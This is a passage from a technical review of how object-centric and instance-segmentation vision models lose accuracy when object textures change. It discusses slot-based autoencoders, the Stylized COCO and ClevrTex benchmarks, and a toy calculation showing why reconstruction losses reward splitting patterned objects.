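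A new texture can raise a model's reconstruction error tenfold even if the mask is perfect. Suppose half of the restyled object's pixels have a grey value of 0.2 and half have 0.8, and the decoder, which has only learned plain surfaces, fills the object with 0.5. The squared error is then 0.09 at every pixel of the object. If the object covers 5% of the image, this adds 0.0045 to the mean squared error. For a model with an error of 0.0005 on the unaltered scene, the total rises to 0.005.

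A large rise in reconstruction error doesn't necessarily mean the representation is bad. The slot may be missing only the fine pattern of the print, which matters little for locating the object and identifying its shape. To see whether the slot has lost anything more important, researchers have to examine its contents directly.

### Do the slots still describe the objects?

Dittadi and colleagues did this by predicting each object's properties, such as its shape, size and position, from the slots. Four of the five datasets come with a full list of these properties for every object. The test has several steps:

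1. Freeze the trained object-centric model, so that nothing in it can change any more, and compute the slots for a set of unaltered scenes.
2. Train a small network, the predictor, to read one slot at a time and output the properties of one object. The same predictor serves all slots.
3. Match the predictions to the true objects, since slots have no fixed order.
4. Apply the predictor to scenes with one altered object, and score that object separately from the others.
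5. Train the predictor again on slots from altered scenes, and see whether its accuracy recovers.

Step 3 matches slots to objects using the pairing with the lowest total error. If slot A has an error of 0.1 for the cube and 0.9 for the ball, and slot B has 0.8 for the cube and 0.3 for the ball, then pairing A with the cube and B with the ball gives a total of 0.4. The opposite pairing gives 1.7, so step 3 uses the first.

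Predictions for the altered object often got worse, while those for the unaltered objects barely changed. This supports the idea that a new texture harms predictions only for the object that has it. If a restyled cube stands next to an ordinary ball, for example, predictions for the ball can stay about as accurate as before.

The altered object's colour is a poor test of a texture change, because a cube covered in Hokusai's wave no longer matches its colour label. Shape, size and position are more informative because style transfer roughly preserves them.

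Step 5 distinguishes between two possible causes of the errors. The slot might still contain the right information, but in a form the predictor can't use because it was trained only on ordinary slots. In that case, retraining the predictor should fix the problem. Or the frozen model might have failed to record the information, in which case retraining could not recover it. Retraining did not significantly improve the predictions, which suggests that the frozen model failed to record the information.

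Using a single style image makes this result more convincing in one respect. Every restyled object had the same wave pattern, so the retrained predictor only had to learn how slots change under one texture. If the information had still been in the slots in a consistent but shifted form, this was about the easiest case in which to find it.

However, the information may still be present even if a small predictor retrained on limited data cannot recover it. When Slot Attention produces a good mask, the slot must still contain the object's location and outline in some form, because the model generates the mask from the slot.

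An earlier experiment in Dittadi's thesis illustrates this kind of error more concretely. VAEs that store a whole image in one vector were trained on pictures of a robot finger and a cube in eight colours. When the cube had a new colour, the models redrew it in one of the training colours and very often got its rotation wrong, even though rotation does not depend on colour. Adding random noise to the training images made the models much better at inferring properties other than colour, but they still redrew the cube in a familiar colour. Similarly, a slot that receives a restyled object may misrepresent properties that did not change, because the surface is unfamiliar.

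### Cropping and occlusion

Dittadi and colleagues also altered whole scenes. Cropping an image and enlarging what remained often harmed segmentation, but covering part of the scene had only a minor effect. Predictions of most properties got worse under both changes, and retraining again did not restore their accuracy.

The number of objects each change affects helps explain the contrast with texture. Cropping affects every slot because it makes all the objects larger, moves them further apart and pushes some partly out of the picture. Dittadi suggests that occlusion resembles adding one very strange object, which would explain why the masks of the other objects tend to stay accurate. But the occluder also hides parts of those objects, so their slots contain less information about them.

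The study cannot show on its own that the slots are the reason the damage from a new texture stays local, because it lacks a fair comparison with models that have no slots. The researchers trained ordinary VAEs on the same scenes, but a VAE stores the whole scene in one vector, so its predictor has to output the properties of all objects at once, which is a larger and arguably harder task. Dittadi considers the comparison not entirely fair and calls for better ones.

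### From synthetic scenes to pretrained features

The researchers point out that their scenes were synthetic and their models were all autoencoders. Plain objects on simple backgrounds are easy to separate by colour and edges, so a model that can segment a retextured cube in such a scene may still fail on a retextured horse in a meadow. The texture result also depends on a single Hokusai print. A style with weaker contrasts or without the print's sharp contours might have done less damage, or a different kind.

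The autoencoder limit has become more important since then, because many newer object-centric models reconstruct features instead of pixels. The features come from a large network pretrained on photographs, often DINO or its successor DINOv2, which were both trained without labels. Such a model only has to reproduce the network's features for the wave pattern, not the pattern itself, and the network's training photographs included a great variety of surfaces.

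*Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (2026) offers some evidence that this helps. The paper connects object-centric models to a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Its tests include OOD-CV, a collection of photographs with unusual textures and backgrounds. Most of the object-centric models were competitive with DINOv2 on OOD-CV, although they describe each image with far fewer vectors. Across the robustness tasks, models that reconstruct features generally did better than models that reconstruct images. These scores measure the answers, not whether the masks were correct.

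*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) comes closer to the original experiment because it changes the appearance of individual objects. It tests world models, which predict how a scene will change when an agent acts, on a simulated task called PushT. A world model with slots built on frozen DINO features kept the highest success rate. The success rate fell moderately for a model that used the DINO features directly, without slots, and collapsed for one trained from scratch with a single vector per image. The paper attributes most of the robustness to the pretrained features, which the first two models share. This weakens the case that slots are the main source of robustness.

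In the same experiments, every model failed when an object's *shape* changed. This is consistent with the triangle's mild effect in Multi-dSprites, because an agent that pushes a block of a different shape has to predict different contacts, and so can fail at the task even if it sees the block correctly.

Researchers have also used the property test on photographs. *QASA* (2026) trains a predictor on frozen slots from COCO images to output each object's category and centre coordinates. According to the paper, the test still has no common protocol and many papers skip it, so *QASA* retrains four earlier models under identical conditions for a fair comparison. Running the same test on COCO images with one restyled object could show whether pretrained features preserve a slot's contents or only its mask.

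Research on newer models has more often changed the whole dataset than the texture of a single object. *On the Transfer of Object-Centric Representation Learning* (2025) examined transfer across seven synthetic and real-world datasets and found that training on diverse photographs improved performance on unfamiliar scenes. Changing the dataset alters textures, shapes, backgrounds and the number of objects at once, so the result supports broader training data but doesn't isolate the effect of texture.

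## How much do segmenters of photographs lose when textures change?

Photographs are a harder test than plain synthetic scenes, because an object and its background can both have detailed surfaces in similar colours. Theodoridis and colleagues ran 68 pretrained models on 61 versions of the COCO validation set. Their study first appeared in 2022 at the computer vision conference ECCV, and all of the models date from 2021 or earlier. The results therefore describe an older generation of supervised segmenters, and newer tests cover only part of what this study tested.

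### One set of photographs in 61 versions

Theodoridis and colleagues paired each of the 5,000 photographs in the validation set with a random painting and kept the pairs fixed, so every model was tested on the same images. They made three series of images, restyling the whole photograph in Stylized COCO, only the objects in Stylized Objects, and only the background in Stylized Background.

Each series contains 20 copies of the validation set. Eleven are blended in feature space, at style strengths from $\alpha=0$ to $\alpha=1$ in steps of 0.1. The other nine are the pixel-blended control, at strengths from 0.1 to 0.9, because at 0 and 1 the control would duplicate existing images. With the original set, the three series make 61 versions of the validation set.

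Of the 68 models, 39 were variants of Mask R-CNN, a widely used design that first finds a box around each object and then classifies the pixels inside it. Five were YOLO detectors, which output only boxes and so can't be compared directly with the rest. The main results are averages over frameworks, which are families of models with the same overall design. This keeps the many Mask R-CNN variants from dominating the results. Models from the same framework tended to lose accuracy in similar ways as the style got stronger.

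### How much accuracy the models kept

The table gives the mean relative AP, which is the share of a model's original AP that it kept. At $\alpha=0$ the images contain stylisation artefacts but no new style.

| Restyled area | Objects scored | Kept at $\alpha=0$ | Kept at $\alpha=1$ | Points lost by $\alpha=0$ | Further points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | All | 58% | 18% | 42 | 40 |
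| Whole image | Small | 19% | 4% | 81 | 15 |
| Whole image | Large | 78% | 28% | 22 | 50 |
| Objects only | All | 72% | 47% | 28 | 25 |
| Objects only | Medium | 70% | 48% | 30 | 22 |
| Objects only | Large | 87% | 56% | 13 | 31 |
| Background only | Small | 63% | 63% | 37 | 0 |
| Background only | Large | 96% | 101% | 4 | −5 |

A model with an AP of 40 on ordinary photographs would score about 7 on fully restyled ones and about 19 if only the objects were restyled. Frameworks differed most on large objects in fully restyled photographs, where the spread around the mean of 56% was 10 points.

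Small objects lost four fifths of their AP to the artefacts alone. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect that the difference between shape and texture disappears for very small objects in COCO. If a bird is only 15 pixels wide, a small error in redrawing its feathers is also an error in its outline. Large objects are therefore better evidence about texture, and they lost most of their AP only after the new style was applied.

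On whole images, relative AP stayed fairly constant until $\alpha$ reached about 0.3 and then fell. On stylised objects, it held until about 0.5.

### Separating artefacts from new texture

Relative AP fell by 53 points on stylised objects, and 28 of those points were already lost at $\alpha=0$. By subtraction, the artefacts caused slightly more than half of the loss and the new style caused the other 25 points. For large objects, the artefacts caused a loss of 13 points and the new style caused a loss of 31.

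This attribution is rough, partly because losses in AP aren't additive. The artefacts lowered models to 72% of their original score, and the new style lowered them further to 47%. Artefacts look like the bigger cause if you subtract, since they removed 28% of the original score and the new style removed 25%. But the new style removed 35% of the score that remained after the artefacts, so it looks like the bigger cause if you compare proportional losses. Neither calculation is wrong, because an object that a model misses at $\alpha=0$ can't be lost again at $\alpha=1$, even if the new texture alone would have been enough to hide it.

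The artefacts may also change with $\alpha$. The decoder learned to turn features with a painting's statistics into pictures, but at $\alpha=0$ it redraws an ordinary photograph. Its errors may be larger or smaller there than on a fully stylised image, so the 28 points may not be the right amount to subtract.

Finally, the two parts of the loss don't cleanly separate artefacts from texture. The processing slightly alters textures even at $\alpha=0$, so a model that depends heavily on texture might lose some of its AP there. The later loss includes the effects of new colours, lower contrast and vanished edges inside the object. The pixel-blended control can't separate these causes either, because it weakens the artefacts and the new style together. But for large objects the new style accounts for about 70% of the loss by subtraction and more by division, so artefacts are unlikely to be the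 main cause.

### Outlines, noise and blur

Models kept 47% of their AP when only the objects had a new style and 18% when the whole image did. They may have benefited from the intact outlines or from fewer altered pixels. Theodoridis and colleagues tested this with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. They applied it to 20% of the pixels in the photographs, made a second version with the noise only inside the objects' masks, and ran 17 of the models on both.

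Applying the noise to whole photographs lowered the scores about as much as full stylisation did. Confining the noise to the objects helped much less than confining the style to them, so the smaller altered area can't fully explain why confining the style helped.

This is probably because the two kinds of damage affect outlines differently. Style transfer follows the structure of the picture and can erase the border between a horse and a field, which masking then restores. Noise is random and leaves more of the border in place, so masking has less to restore. This supports the idea that models use outlines, though the experiment tested only one level of noise.

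In a complementary experiment, Theodoridis and colleagues kept the original texture but blurred a narrow band around the contour of each large object. They left out small and medium objects because the blur too often erased whole parts, such as a horse's legs. Relative AP fell significantly for every model they tested. Mask R-CNN and YOLACT models still lost more from a changed texture with a sharp outline than from the original texture with a blurred outline. The two losses were closer to equal for YOLACT++, SOTR and SOLOv2.

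The comparison between texture and outline depends on how strong the style is and how wide the blur is, which have no common scale, so it doesn't establish that texture matters more to Mask R-CNN. A wider band of blur would probably have lowered accuracy more. The difference between frameworks is more informative because all of them were tested on the same blur and the same paintings.

### What the stylised backgrounds add

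Scores for small objects fell by 37 points when only their surroundings changed, while scores for large objects fell by 4 or fewer. Theodoridis and colleagues take this as evidence that models need context to segment small objects. For example, a small white shape is easier to identify as a tennis ball when the court around it is recognizable.

The results only partly fit this explanation. The full 37-point loss was already present at $\alpha=0$, when the surroundings still looked much like the original ones. Turning the surroundings into brushwork should have made the context far less useful, but relative AP stayed at 63%. Two effects may have cancelled out, with the stranger surroundings lowering the scores and the sharper seam around each object raising them. Or the loss may have come mostly from damaged background pixels right beside the object, which would affect small objects more and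 has little to do with recognising the scene.

The score for large objects rose from 96% to 101% of the score on untouched photographs, which suggests that the seam can help a little. With the same seam but a new surface, the score was only 56%. The seam is therefore unlikely to explain why stylised objects are hard for these models to segment.

The researchers conclude that no model simply traced the painted areas. AP cannot fully establish this, because it also depends on the label the model gives each object. All the losses in the table therefore combine errors in finding, naming and outlining objects.

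### Are the new colours to blame?

Two measurements by Theodoridis and colleagues together suggest that colour is not the main cause of the later losses. The models' scores hardly changed up to about $\alpha=0.3$, where the distance between the colour histograms levels off, and most of the further loss came after that.

Models did about as badly on the salt-and-pepper images as on stylised images at $\alpha=1$. Yet the salt-and-pepper images had about the same colour distance as stylised images at $\alpha=0.7$, which is on the level part of the curve. Images with similar colour distances can therefore produce very different scores, and a large change in the overall mix of colours is not enough to cause the loss.

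But this does not completely rule out colour as a cause. A histogram records how many pixels have each value but not where they are, so the distance would be 0 if a brown horse and a green field of equal area swapped colours. Different colours can also be the same distance from the original, as grey values of 0.3 and 0.7 are from 0.5. The colours, and the contrast between the horse and the field, can therefore keep changing after the distance has levelled off. A model might also segment objects correctly in new colours when the texture is familiar but fail when both are unfamiliar.

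Editing one property at a time gives a more direct answer. In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) edited photographs from text descriptions using a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. For example, they could make a bus blue or give it a wood or stone surface. Colour and material edits changed only the largest object, while weather and style edits changed the whole scene. They tested 13 semantic segmentation models published between 2017 and 2024 on edited photographs from the Pascal and COCO collections. The table gives the mean mIoU out of 100.

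| Images | Pascal | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4 | 44.6 |
| Processed without any edit | 83.2 | 43.9 |
| One object in a new colour | 80.5 | 41.9 |
| One object in a new material | 60.0 | 39.2 |
| New weather | 79.6 | 37.5 |
| New style | 76.2 | 35.6 |

Compared with the processed but unedited images, scores on Pascal fell by 23 points when objects were given a new material and by less than 3 when they were given a new colour. On COCO, they fell by 4.7 and 2.0 points respectively. A new material usually changes an object's colour as well as its texture, as with a wooden bus, but changing colour alone lowered scores much less.

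Yin and colleagues state that all models are more vulnerable to changes in material than to any other change in appearance. Their averages support this for Pascal but not for COCO, where changes in weather and style both lower scores more than changes in material. This is probably because the COCO labels include 91 background categories, such as ground and sky, and editing one object's material does not change these. Comparing material with colour is fairer, because both edits affect the same area.

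The processing itself lowered scores by only about 1 point on average, so artefacts are a much smaller problem here than in Stylized COCO. This may be partly because every edited object covers more than 20% of its picture, and artefacts also affected large objects least in the older test. However, filtering the edited images may hide some of the harm. Yin and colleagues excluded pixels from the scoring if a reference model's error there was more than twice its average for that class. This removes faulty edits, but it could also remove places where a correct edit caused the model to make errors.

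### Which designs held up

An instance segmentation model has a backbone, which extracts features from the image, and a neck, which selects and combines features from different layers. The framework determines how the model turns these features into separate objects. Theodoridis and colleagues compared frameworks using the same backbone and neck wherever possible.

YOLACT++ was the most robust framework overall, and SOTR and SOLOv2 did best on medium and large objects. All three differ from Mask R-CNN, which classifies pixels inside a proposed box. YOLACT++ generates a set of masks covering the whole image and combines them in different proportions for each object. SOLOv2 divides the image into a grid and predicts a category and a mask for each cell, and SOTR works similarly but uses a transformer.

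DETR, which predicts all objects at once as a set, was the least robust, although its designers built it mainly to find bounding boxes. More surprisingly, BMask and BCNet did no better than Mask R-CNN. BMask has a component for preserving boundaries, and BCNet models overlapping objects in separate layers, which might have made both less dependent on texture.

The three robust frameworks all use some kind of dynamic convolution, in which the operation adapts to the input. In SOLOv2 and SOTR, the network computes the filter weights from the image. YOLACT++ uses deformable convolutions, which keep their weights but learn where in the image to sample. Deformable convolutions also made other frameworks consistently more robust. This is better evidence for them than the success of YOLACT++, because YOLACT++ also differs from its predecessor in how it scores its masks. The evidence for SOLOv2 and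 SOTR comes from two models each, with no matching versions that lack dynamic convolution.

Relative AP may also make some of these frameworks look more robust than they are. On ordinary photographs, SOLOv2 and Mask R-CNN with the same 50-layer backbone had almost the same overall AP (37.6 and 37.2), but on small objects SOLOv2 scored 8.8 and Mask R-CNN 18.6. Small objects are the most affected by texture changes, so a model that already finds few of them has less AP to lose. This can't fully explain the results, because SOLOv2 also did well on medium and large objects scored separately, and DETR came last even though it was also weak on small objects.

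Theodoridis and colleagues point out in their supplement that models rank differently by absolute AP than by the share of AP they keep. A YOLACT++ model with an AP of 33.7 on ordinary photographs would score 18.5 if it kept 55% of that AP. One of the strongest Swin Transformer models started at 45.0 and would score 20.3 if it kept only 45%. Someone choosing a model for photographs with strange textures would prefer the Swin model, despite its larger relative loss.

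Deeper backbones were generally more robust, though for small objects the effect of depth was less clear and often reversed. Swin Transformers were more robust than convolutional backbones of similar size. The feature pyramid network, a popular neck that combines features from several layers to handle objects of different sizes, was consistently the least robust.

### Pretraining and data augmentation

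Most of the backbones had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before training on COCO. Others had learned without labels or started from random weights. This choice of starting point made little difference to texture robustness, though the most robust combination was random weights plus training on images enlarged or shrunk by large random amounts.

This is evidence against the idea that segmentation models inherit their texture bias from ImageNet, but it does not show where the bias comes from. All of the models later trained on COCO, which could have given them the same bias or erased earlier differences. Theodoridis and colleagues favour architecture as the more important factor, because some designs did much better than others after training on the same photographs.

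In the tests by Yin and colleagues, open-vocabulary models, which accept class names as text, were the most robust to changes in appearance. On Pascal objects with a new material, the open-vocabulary model CAT-Seg kept 83% of its mIoU, compared with 70% for the transformer model Mask2Former and 59% for PSPNet, a convolutional model from 2017. Open-vocabulary models build on networks trained on very large collections of images with text, so pretraining may matter after all when the data are broad enough. However, these models also have different architectures and stronger backbones.

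Common data augmentation made Mask2Former worse at segmenting objects with new materials. Yin and colleagues trained the model with four augmentation methods, such as covering parts of the image or adding blur and noise. All four raised its mIoU on unedited Pascal images, from 87.5 to between 89.6 and 91.6, but lowered it on objects with a new material, from 61.5 to between 48.5 and 56.8.

### Newer tests that separate individual objects

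Yin and colleagues test semantic segmentation, which does not separate individual objects. They also criticise the images in Stylized COCO as highly unrealistic. Natural images with unfamiliar appearances can cause large losses. On *COCO-O* (2023), a collection with six kinds of natural distribution shift, the older box detector Faster R-CNN lost 55.7% of its performance. However, those images differ from COCO in more than texture, and the result is for boxes instead of masks.

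Current models that produce a separate mask for each object usually take a text prompt. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five such models on objects with misleading surfaces. For example, an image generator repainted a suitcase with a giraffe's pattern but kept its outline. The segmentation model then had to find the object when given the prompt "suitcase" and reject the prompt "giraffe". The benchmark has 1,111 of these repainted objects and 593 images in which the object keeps its surface but gets a misleading background.

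The mask score in the table, out of 100, measures how well a model's masks match the true ones when the prompt is correct. The last column gives the share of repainted objects for which the model accepted the misleading prompt.

| Model | Mask score, repainted object | Mask score, new background | Accepted the misleading prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 68.3 | 71.7 | 10.3% |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 90.5% |
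| YOLO-World | 51.8 | 57.6 | 18.7% |
| OWLv2 with SAM | 51.1 | 58.4 | 7.0% |
| OpenSeeD | 46.1 | 47.9 | 1.1% |

All five scored lower on repainted objects than on objects with their own surface, but only by 0.7 to 7.3 points. The two groups contain different photographs, so this difference is a rough estimate of the effect of texture. The main results of Liang and colleagues don't include scores for the same photographs before editing, so a loss like those for Stylized COCO can't be calculated from them.

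Their images are also easier in one respect, because human reviewers rejected edits that no longer matched the mask. The reviewers kept only 2,146 of 48,423 edited images across the whole benchmark. Stylized COCO was not filtered this way and includes objects that had almost vanished. The small differences in the table may therefore reflect clearer images as well as better models.

Using two prompts per object lets the benchmark distinguish between finding an object and knowing what it is. Grounded SAM 2 had the second-best mask score but accepted nine out of ten misleading prompts, so its masks are weak evidence that it recognised the suitcase. The new surface completely replaced the object's identity in only 0.5% to 1.9% of cases, where a model failed to find the suitcase when prompted with "suitcase" but masked it when prompted with "giraffe".

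Some of the remaining errors probably come from failing to recognize the object rather than from drawing its mask. When the language model GPT-5.5 used SAM 3 as a tool and checked SAM 3's results, the mask score on repainted objects rose from 68.3 to 76.6.

Another part of the benchmark changes what an object is made of, for instance by turning a living dove into an amethyst sculpture. The correct prompt is then "amethyst crystal" and the misleading one is "living dove". The five systems accepted the misleading prompt in 63% to 99% of cases, which Liang and colleagues count as a serious failure. In Stylized COCO, the same kind of response would be correct and could count as robustness to texture, because a bird with a strange surface is still a bird.

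## Why can a new texture do more harm than a new colour or shape?

When Dittadi and colleagues altered one object in a synthetic scene, a new texture lowered the ARI more often than a new colour or shape did. For models that learn to segment by reconstructing images, this may be partly because a recoloured object is still uniform, unlike a patterned one.

### How reconstruction rewards splitting

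In an illustrative model, each slot can fill its mask with only one flat grey value. Real slots can do more.

A slot that outputs a single grey value can reproduce a plain object with a value of 0.2 without error. If the object's colour changes to 0.8, the slot can output 0.8 instead, again without error. A new outline also adds no error, provided the mask can follow it. But if half of the object's pixels are 0.2 and the other half are 0.8, the best single value is 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.09 per pixel. Two slots, one for the dark pixels and one for the light ones, have no error.

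Many of these models treat the difference between the image and the reconstruction as random noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$. The training loss then contains the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$. With $\sigma=0.1$, the extra cost of using one slot is

$$\frac{0.09}{2\times 0.1^2}=4.5\ \text{nats per pixel}$$

A nat is a unit of log-probability. A difference of 4.5 nats means that the two-slot version makes each pixel's value about 90 times as probable. Some models penalise the information stored in each vector, so a second slot may add a penalty. But if that penalty were 50 nats, the gain from 12 pixels would be enough to outweigh it.

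The same incentive can also lead a model to group pixels from different objects. Suppose a scene has two objects with this pattern and the model has two slots for them. The error is 0.09 per pixel if each slot represents one object. It falls to 0 if one slot represents all the dark pixels and the other all the light pixels, but the foreground ARI is then also about 0.

Segmentation therefore depends heavily on how much visual detail a single slot can reconstruct. Engelcke, Parker Jones and Posner (2020) studied this in *Reconstruction Bottlenecks in Object-Centric Generative Models*, using GENESIS, which normally has a fairly weak decoder for the appearance of each region. They replaced that decoder with a more powerful one and varied the size of the appearance vector from 1 to 16 numbers. When the vector was too large, the model consistently put the whole scene into one region, because one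 region was enough to reconstruct everything. When it was very small, the reconstructions and masks got worse. With the original decoder, the model divided scenes into regions at every size they tried, from 1 to 256.

So the model needs a limit that lets a slot reproduce one object but not a whole scene. Engelcke and his co-authors thought such a limit could be enough when the parts of a scene are about equally complex. They left open what would happen in a room with plain walls and elaborate furniture. A patterned cube among plain ones raises the same problem, because a slot that can reproduce the pattern may also be able to reproduce two plain cubes together.

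### Why the incentive does not predict the masks at test time

The 4.5 nats favour learning certain masks during training. At test time the model's weights are fixed, and no step minimises the reconstruction error. The three rounds of Slot Attention compare features with slots and do not use the reconstruction. A trained model can therefore keep a patterned object in one slot and still reconstruct it badly.

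An encoder trained on plain objects can learn to group neighbouring pixels of the same colour or to group everything inside a closed outline. The two methods give nearly the same masks on those objects, so training does little to favour either. Both still work when an object has a new uniform colour, but only grouping by outline works when the object is patterned. Encoders that rely partly on uniform colour should therefore show a moderate drop in ARI on patterned objects, though such a drop could have other causes, such as unfamiliar features in the early layers.

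### Training on patterned objects

Papa, Winther and Dittadi (2022) looked at the training incentive more directly in *Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations of Complex Textures*. They trained MONet and Slot Attention on scenes in which every object already had a complex texture, so the experiment did not involve a distribution shift at test time. The scenes came from Multi-dSprites and from CLEVR, the latter with at most six objects. They restyled each image after van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, then used the true masks to paste the restyled objects onto the original plain background.

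MONet divided the scenes mainly by colour. A single slot often contained similarly coloured fragments of several objects that were far apart, and each object was spread over several slots. Papa and his co-authors call this hyper-segmentation. Over-segmentation also splits objects, but no slot mixes pieces of different objects. Slot Attention sometimes over-segmented objects but did not group distant fragments this way.

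With its standard settings, MONet had a considerably lower reconstruction error than Slot Attention but also a significantly lower ARI. Slot Attention blurred the fine detail of the brushwork and mostly kept to the objects' shapes. In the plain scenes that Dittadi and colleagues studied, lower reconstruction error generally went with better segmentation, but this relationship does not always hold when objects are textured.

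*Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures* (Papa, Winther and Dittadi), a workshop version of the study, shows the image each slot produced before the masks were applied. MONet's slots contained mostly plain colours, much like the slots in the toy example. Its attention network reproduced the texture by assigning pixels to each colour.

#### Attempts to fix the problem

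Papa and his co-authors then tried to make MONet give up some detail for better masks. They ran 36 combinations of settings, including two values of $\sigma$ for the foreground. In the toy example, $\sigma=0.05$ gives an incentive of 18 nats per pixel to split the object, and $\sigma=0.5$ gives only 0.18. But the larger value made the reconstructions worse and lowered the ARI, which suggests that this incentive isn't the whole problem.

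This is evidence that the loss is not the only cause, though each combination had only one training run. A larger $\sigma$ also weakens the training incentive to find objects, so the result doesn't show that the incentive to split is harmless.

Removing some of the connections that carry fine detail through MONet's attention network worked slightly better when $\sigma$ was small. However, the ARI rose mainly because the slots held bigger patches, which still did not correspond to objects. The best version of MONet produced blurred reconstructions and still hyper-segmented.

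Slot Attention improved much more. A far deeper encoder and decoder, together with larger slots, raised its ARI and lowered its reconstruction error. Its ARI on Multi-dSprites was still not very high, probably because the shapes there can overlap so much that their visible parts are ambiguous.

Larger slots alone did not solve the problem for either model. Papa and colleagues tried sizes from 8 to 128 numbers for MONet and from 32 to 512 for Slot Attention. Larger slots reduced the reconstruction error, but MONet's masks got worse, and Slot Attention became unstable at the largest sizes. The workshop version instead reports no significant change in ARI. With two runs per size, this disagreement is not surprising.

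#### One module or two?

Papa and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to their architecture. Slot Attention decodes mask and appearance together, whereas MONet's separate attention network can select scattered pixels of one colour, which are easy for the appearance network to reconstruct. They therefore recommend a single module for both mask and appearance.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison involves only two models, which also differ in other ways, such as whether they find regions one at a time or all at once.

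It also seems possible to separate shape from texture without MONet's problem. *Explicitly Disentangled Representations in Object-Centric Learning* (Majellaro, 2025) reserves one part of each slot for shape and another for texture. This improved the baseline's scores in most cases, and the model could transfer textures between objects of different shapes. The freedom to pick scattered pixels may therefore do more harm than the separation itself.

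The masks also affected what information the slots contained. When Papa and his co-authors trained a small network to predict object properties from the slots, its accuracy correlated strongly with the ARI and much more weakly with the reconstruction error. It is hard to predict the size of one object from a slot that holds the blue parts of three. MONet did consistently worse than Slot Attention.

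### ClevrTex: different textures, similar failures

The Starry Night experiments used one painting and two models. *ClevrTex* (Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht, 2021) provides independent evidence from rendered scenes that use 60 materials, such as brickwork, rocks and fabrics, on both the objects and the background. All ten models trained on these scenes had difficulty segmenting them.

They also made two test sets for the trained models. One has 25 new materials and four new shapes. In the other, a single material covers everything in the scene, so only light, shadow and perspective reveal the objects. The table shows results for four of the models. The first four columns give mIoU out of 100, which here includes the background, and the last gives the reconstruction error on ClevrTex. The first column comes from separate models trained on the original plain CLEVR scenes.

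| Model | CLEVR | ClevrTex | New materials and shapes | Camouflaged | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 59.9 | 42.3 | 40.8 | 17.6 | 383 |
| IODINE | 45.1 | 29.2 | 26.3 | 17.5 | 340 |
| Slot Attention | 36.6 | 22.6 | 21.0 | 19.8 | 254 |
| MONet | 30.7 | 19.8 | 19.3 | 10.5 | 146 |

Ranking the four models by segmentation exactly reverses their ranking by reconstruction. MONet again reproduced the surfaces best and segmented worst. GNM, which looks for objects inside small boxes, had the best masks of all ten models despite its large reconstruction error. Karazija and colleagues suggest that ignoring confusing details may help more than representing them. The boxes probably help too, because they prevent a slot from collecting fragments from across the scene.

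Models that reconstruct whole images pixel by pixel, such as MONet, IODINE and Slot Attention, tended to segment images into regions of consistent colour. These regions occasionally matched an object if its material was simple. Large patterns and changes in lighting caused over-segmentation. On the camouflaged scenes, models tended to use different slots for lighter and darker areas.

After the models had trained on textured scenes, switching to unfamiliar materials and shapes lowered mIoU by only 0.5 to 2.9 points, but GNM's reconstruction error rose from 383 to 626. The small drop in mIoU suggests that the complexity of a texture can be a bigger problem for these models than its novelty, although low scores also have less room to fall.

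GNM's drop of nearly 18 points between CLEVR and ClevrTex fits this explanation. The other three drops in the table are less reliable because those models' CLEVR scores varied widely between runs. Slot Attention's standard deviation on CLEVR was 25 points, which is larger than its drop.

Two other versions of the dataset put the texture only on the objects or only on the background. GNM scored 26.5 with textured objects and 49.8 with textured backgrounds, and IODINE scored 23.8 and 39.9. These results would be expected if texture on an object causes models to split it. But MONet did better with textured objects (38.7) than with textured backgrounds (23.7), so whether texture does more harm on the objects or on the background depends on the model. The scores have no error ranges, so small differences between them may not mean much.

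### Were the colour and shape changes as large?

Texture, colour and shape can be ranked fairly only if the changes to them are comparable in size. Dittadi and colleagues tested whether models could cope with several kinds of unfamiliar object, and did not match the sizes of the changes.

No dataset had all three changes (colour, shape and texture). Colour changes appeared only in CLEVR, Tetrominoes and Shapestacks, and the new shape appeared only in Multi-dSprites, so there is no direct comparison between colour and shape.

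The plain triangle is also about as easy to segment as a new shape can be. The models might have had much more trouble with a comb, a thin ring or a plant with many leaves.

Yang and Yang (2023), in *Benchmarking and Analysis of Unsupervised Object Segmentation from Real-world Single Images*, define two measures that make the imbalance clearer. An object's colour gradient is the average strength of the brightness changes inside its mask, excluding the border. Its shape concavity is

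$$1-\frac{\text{area of the object}}{\text{area of its convex hull}}$$

where the convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains the object. A triangle has a concavity of 0. The hearts in the Multi-dSprites training images have a higher value, so by this measure the triangle is simpler than some of the familiar shapes. A flat square has a colour gradient of 0 before and after recolouring. Style transfer, on the other hand, adds brightness changes throughout the object. The texture change therefore made objects more complicated, while the other two mostly replaced one simple property with another.

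Yang and Yang also simplified one property at a time in real photographs and trained models from scratch on the results. Filling each object with its mean colour helped almost all methods significantly, while simplifying the outlines helped less. This comparison is fairer because both changes start from the same images. But removing all of an object's texture may simplify it more than smoothing its outline does, and the experiment tests what models can learn, not how they handle a sudden change at test time.

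Matching the changes by their effect on pixel values would not settle the issue either. In the toy example, recolouring the object from 0.2 to 0.8 gives a mean squared change of 0.36. Adding the two-tone pattern changes only half the pixels, so the mean squared change is 0.18. The pattern is the smaller change by this measure, but it is the only one a single slot can't reproduce.

Style transfer also changes an object's colour, so some of the harm attributed to the *Great Wave* texture may come from its blues and creams. A simple control would be to fill the object with the average colour of its stylised version. If the model segments the flat object correctly but fails on the stylised one, the average colour is not the cause. There is better evidence from photographs that colour is not the main cause, but it comes from supervised models that don't learn by reconstruction.

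Some models that had learned to reconstruct plain objects performed worse with the detailed pattern of one print than with the recolourings and the triangle they were tested on. Given the objections above, this does not show that texture is generally more harmful than colour or shape.

The toy example suggests that a new texture probably does more harm because it adds variation inside the object. If so, a shirt with two large blocks of colour could be hard to segment even without fine texture, and a faint pattern could be harmless. With grey values of 0.45 and 0.55, for instance, the incentive to split the object falls from 4.5 nats per pixel to 0.125.

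### Do pretrained features remove the problem?

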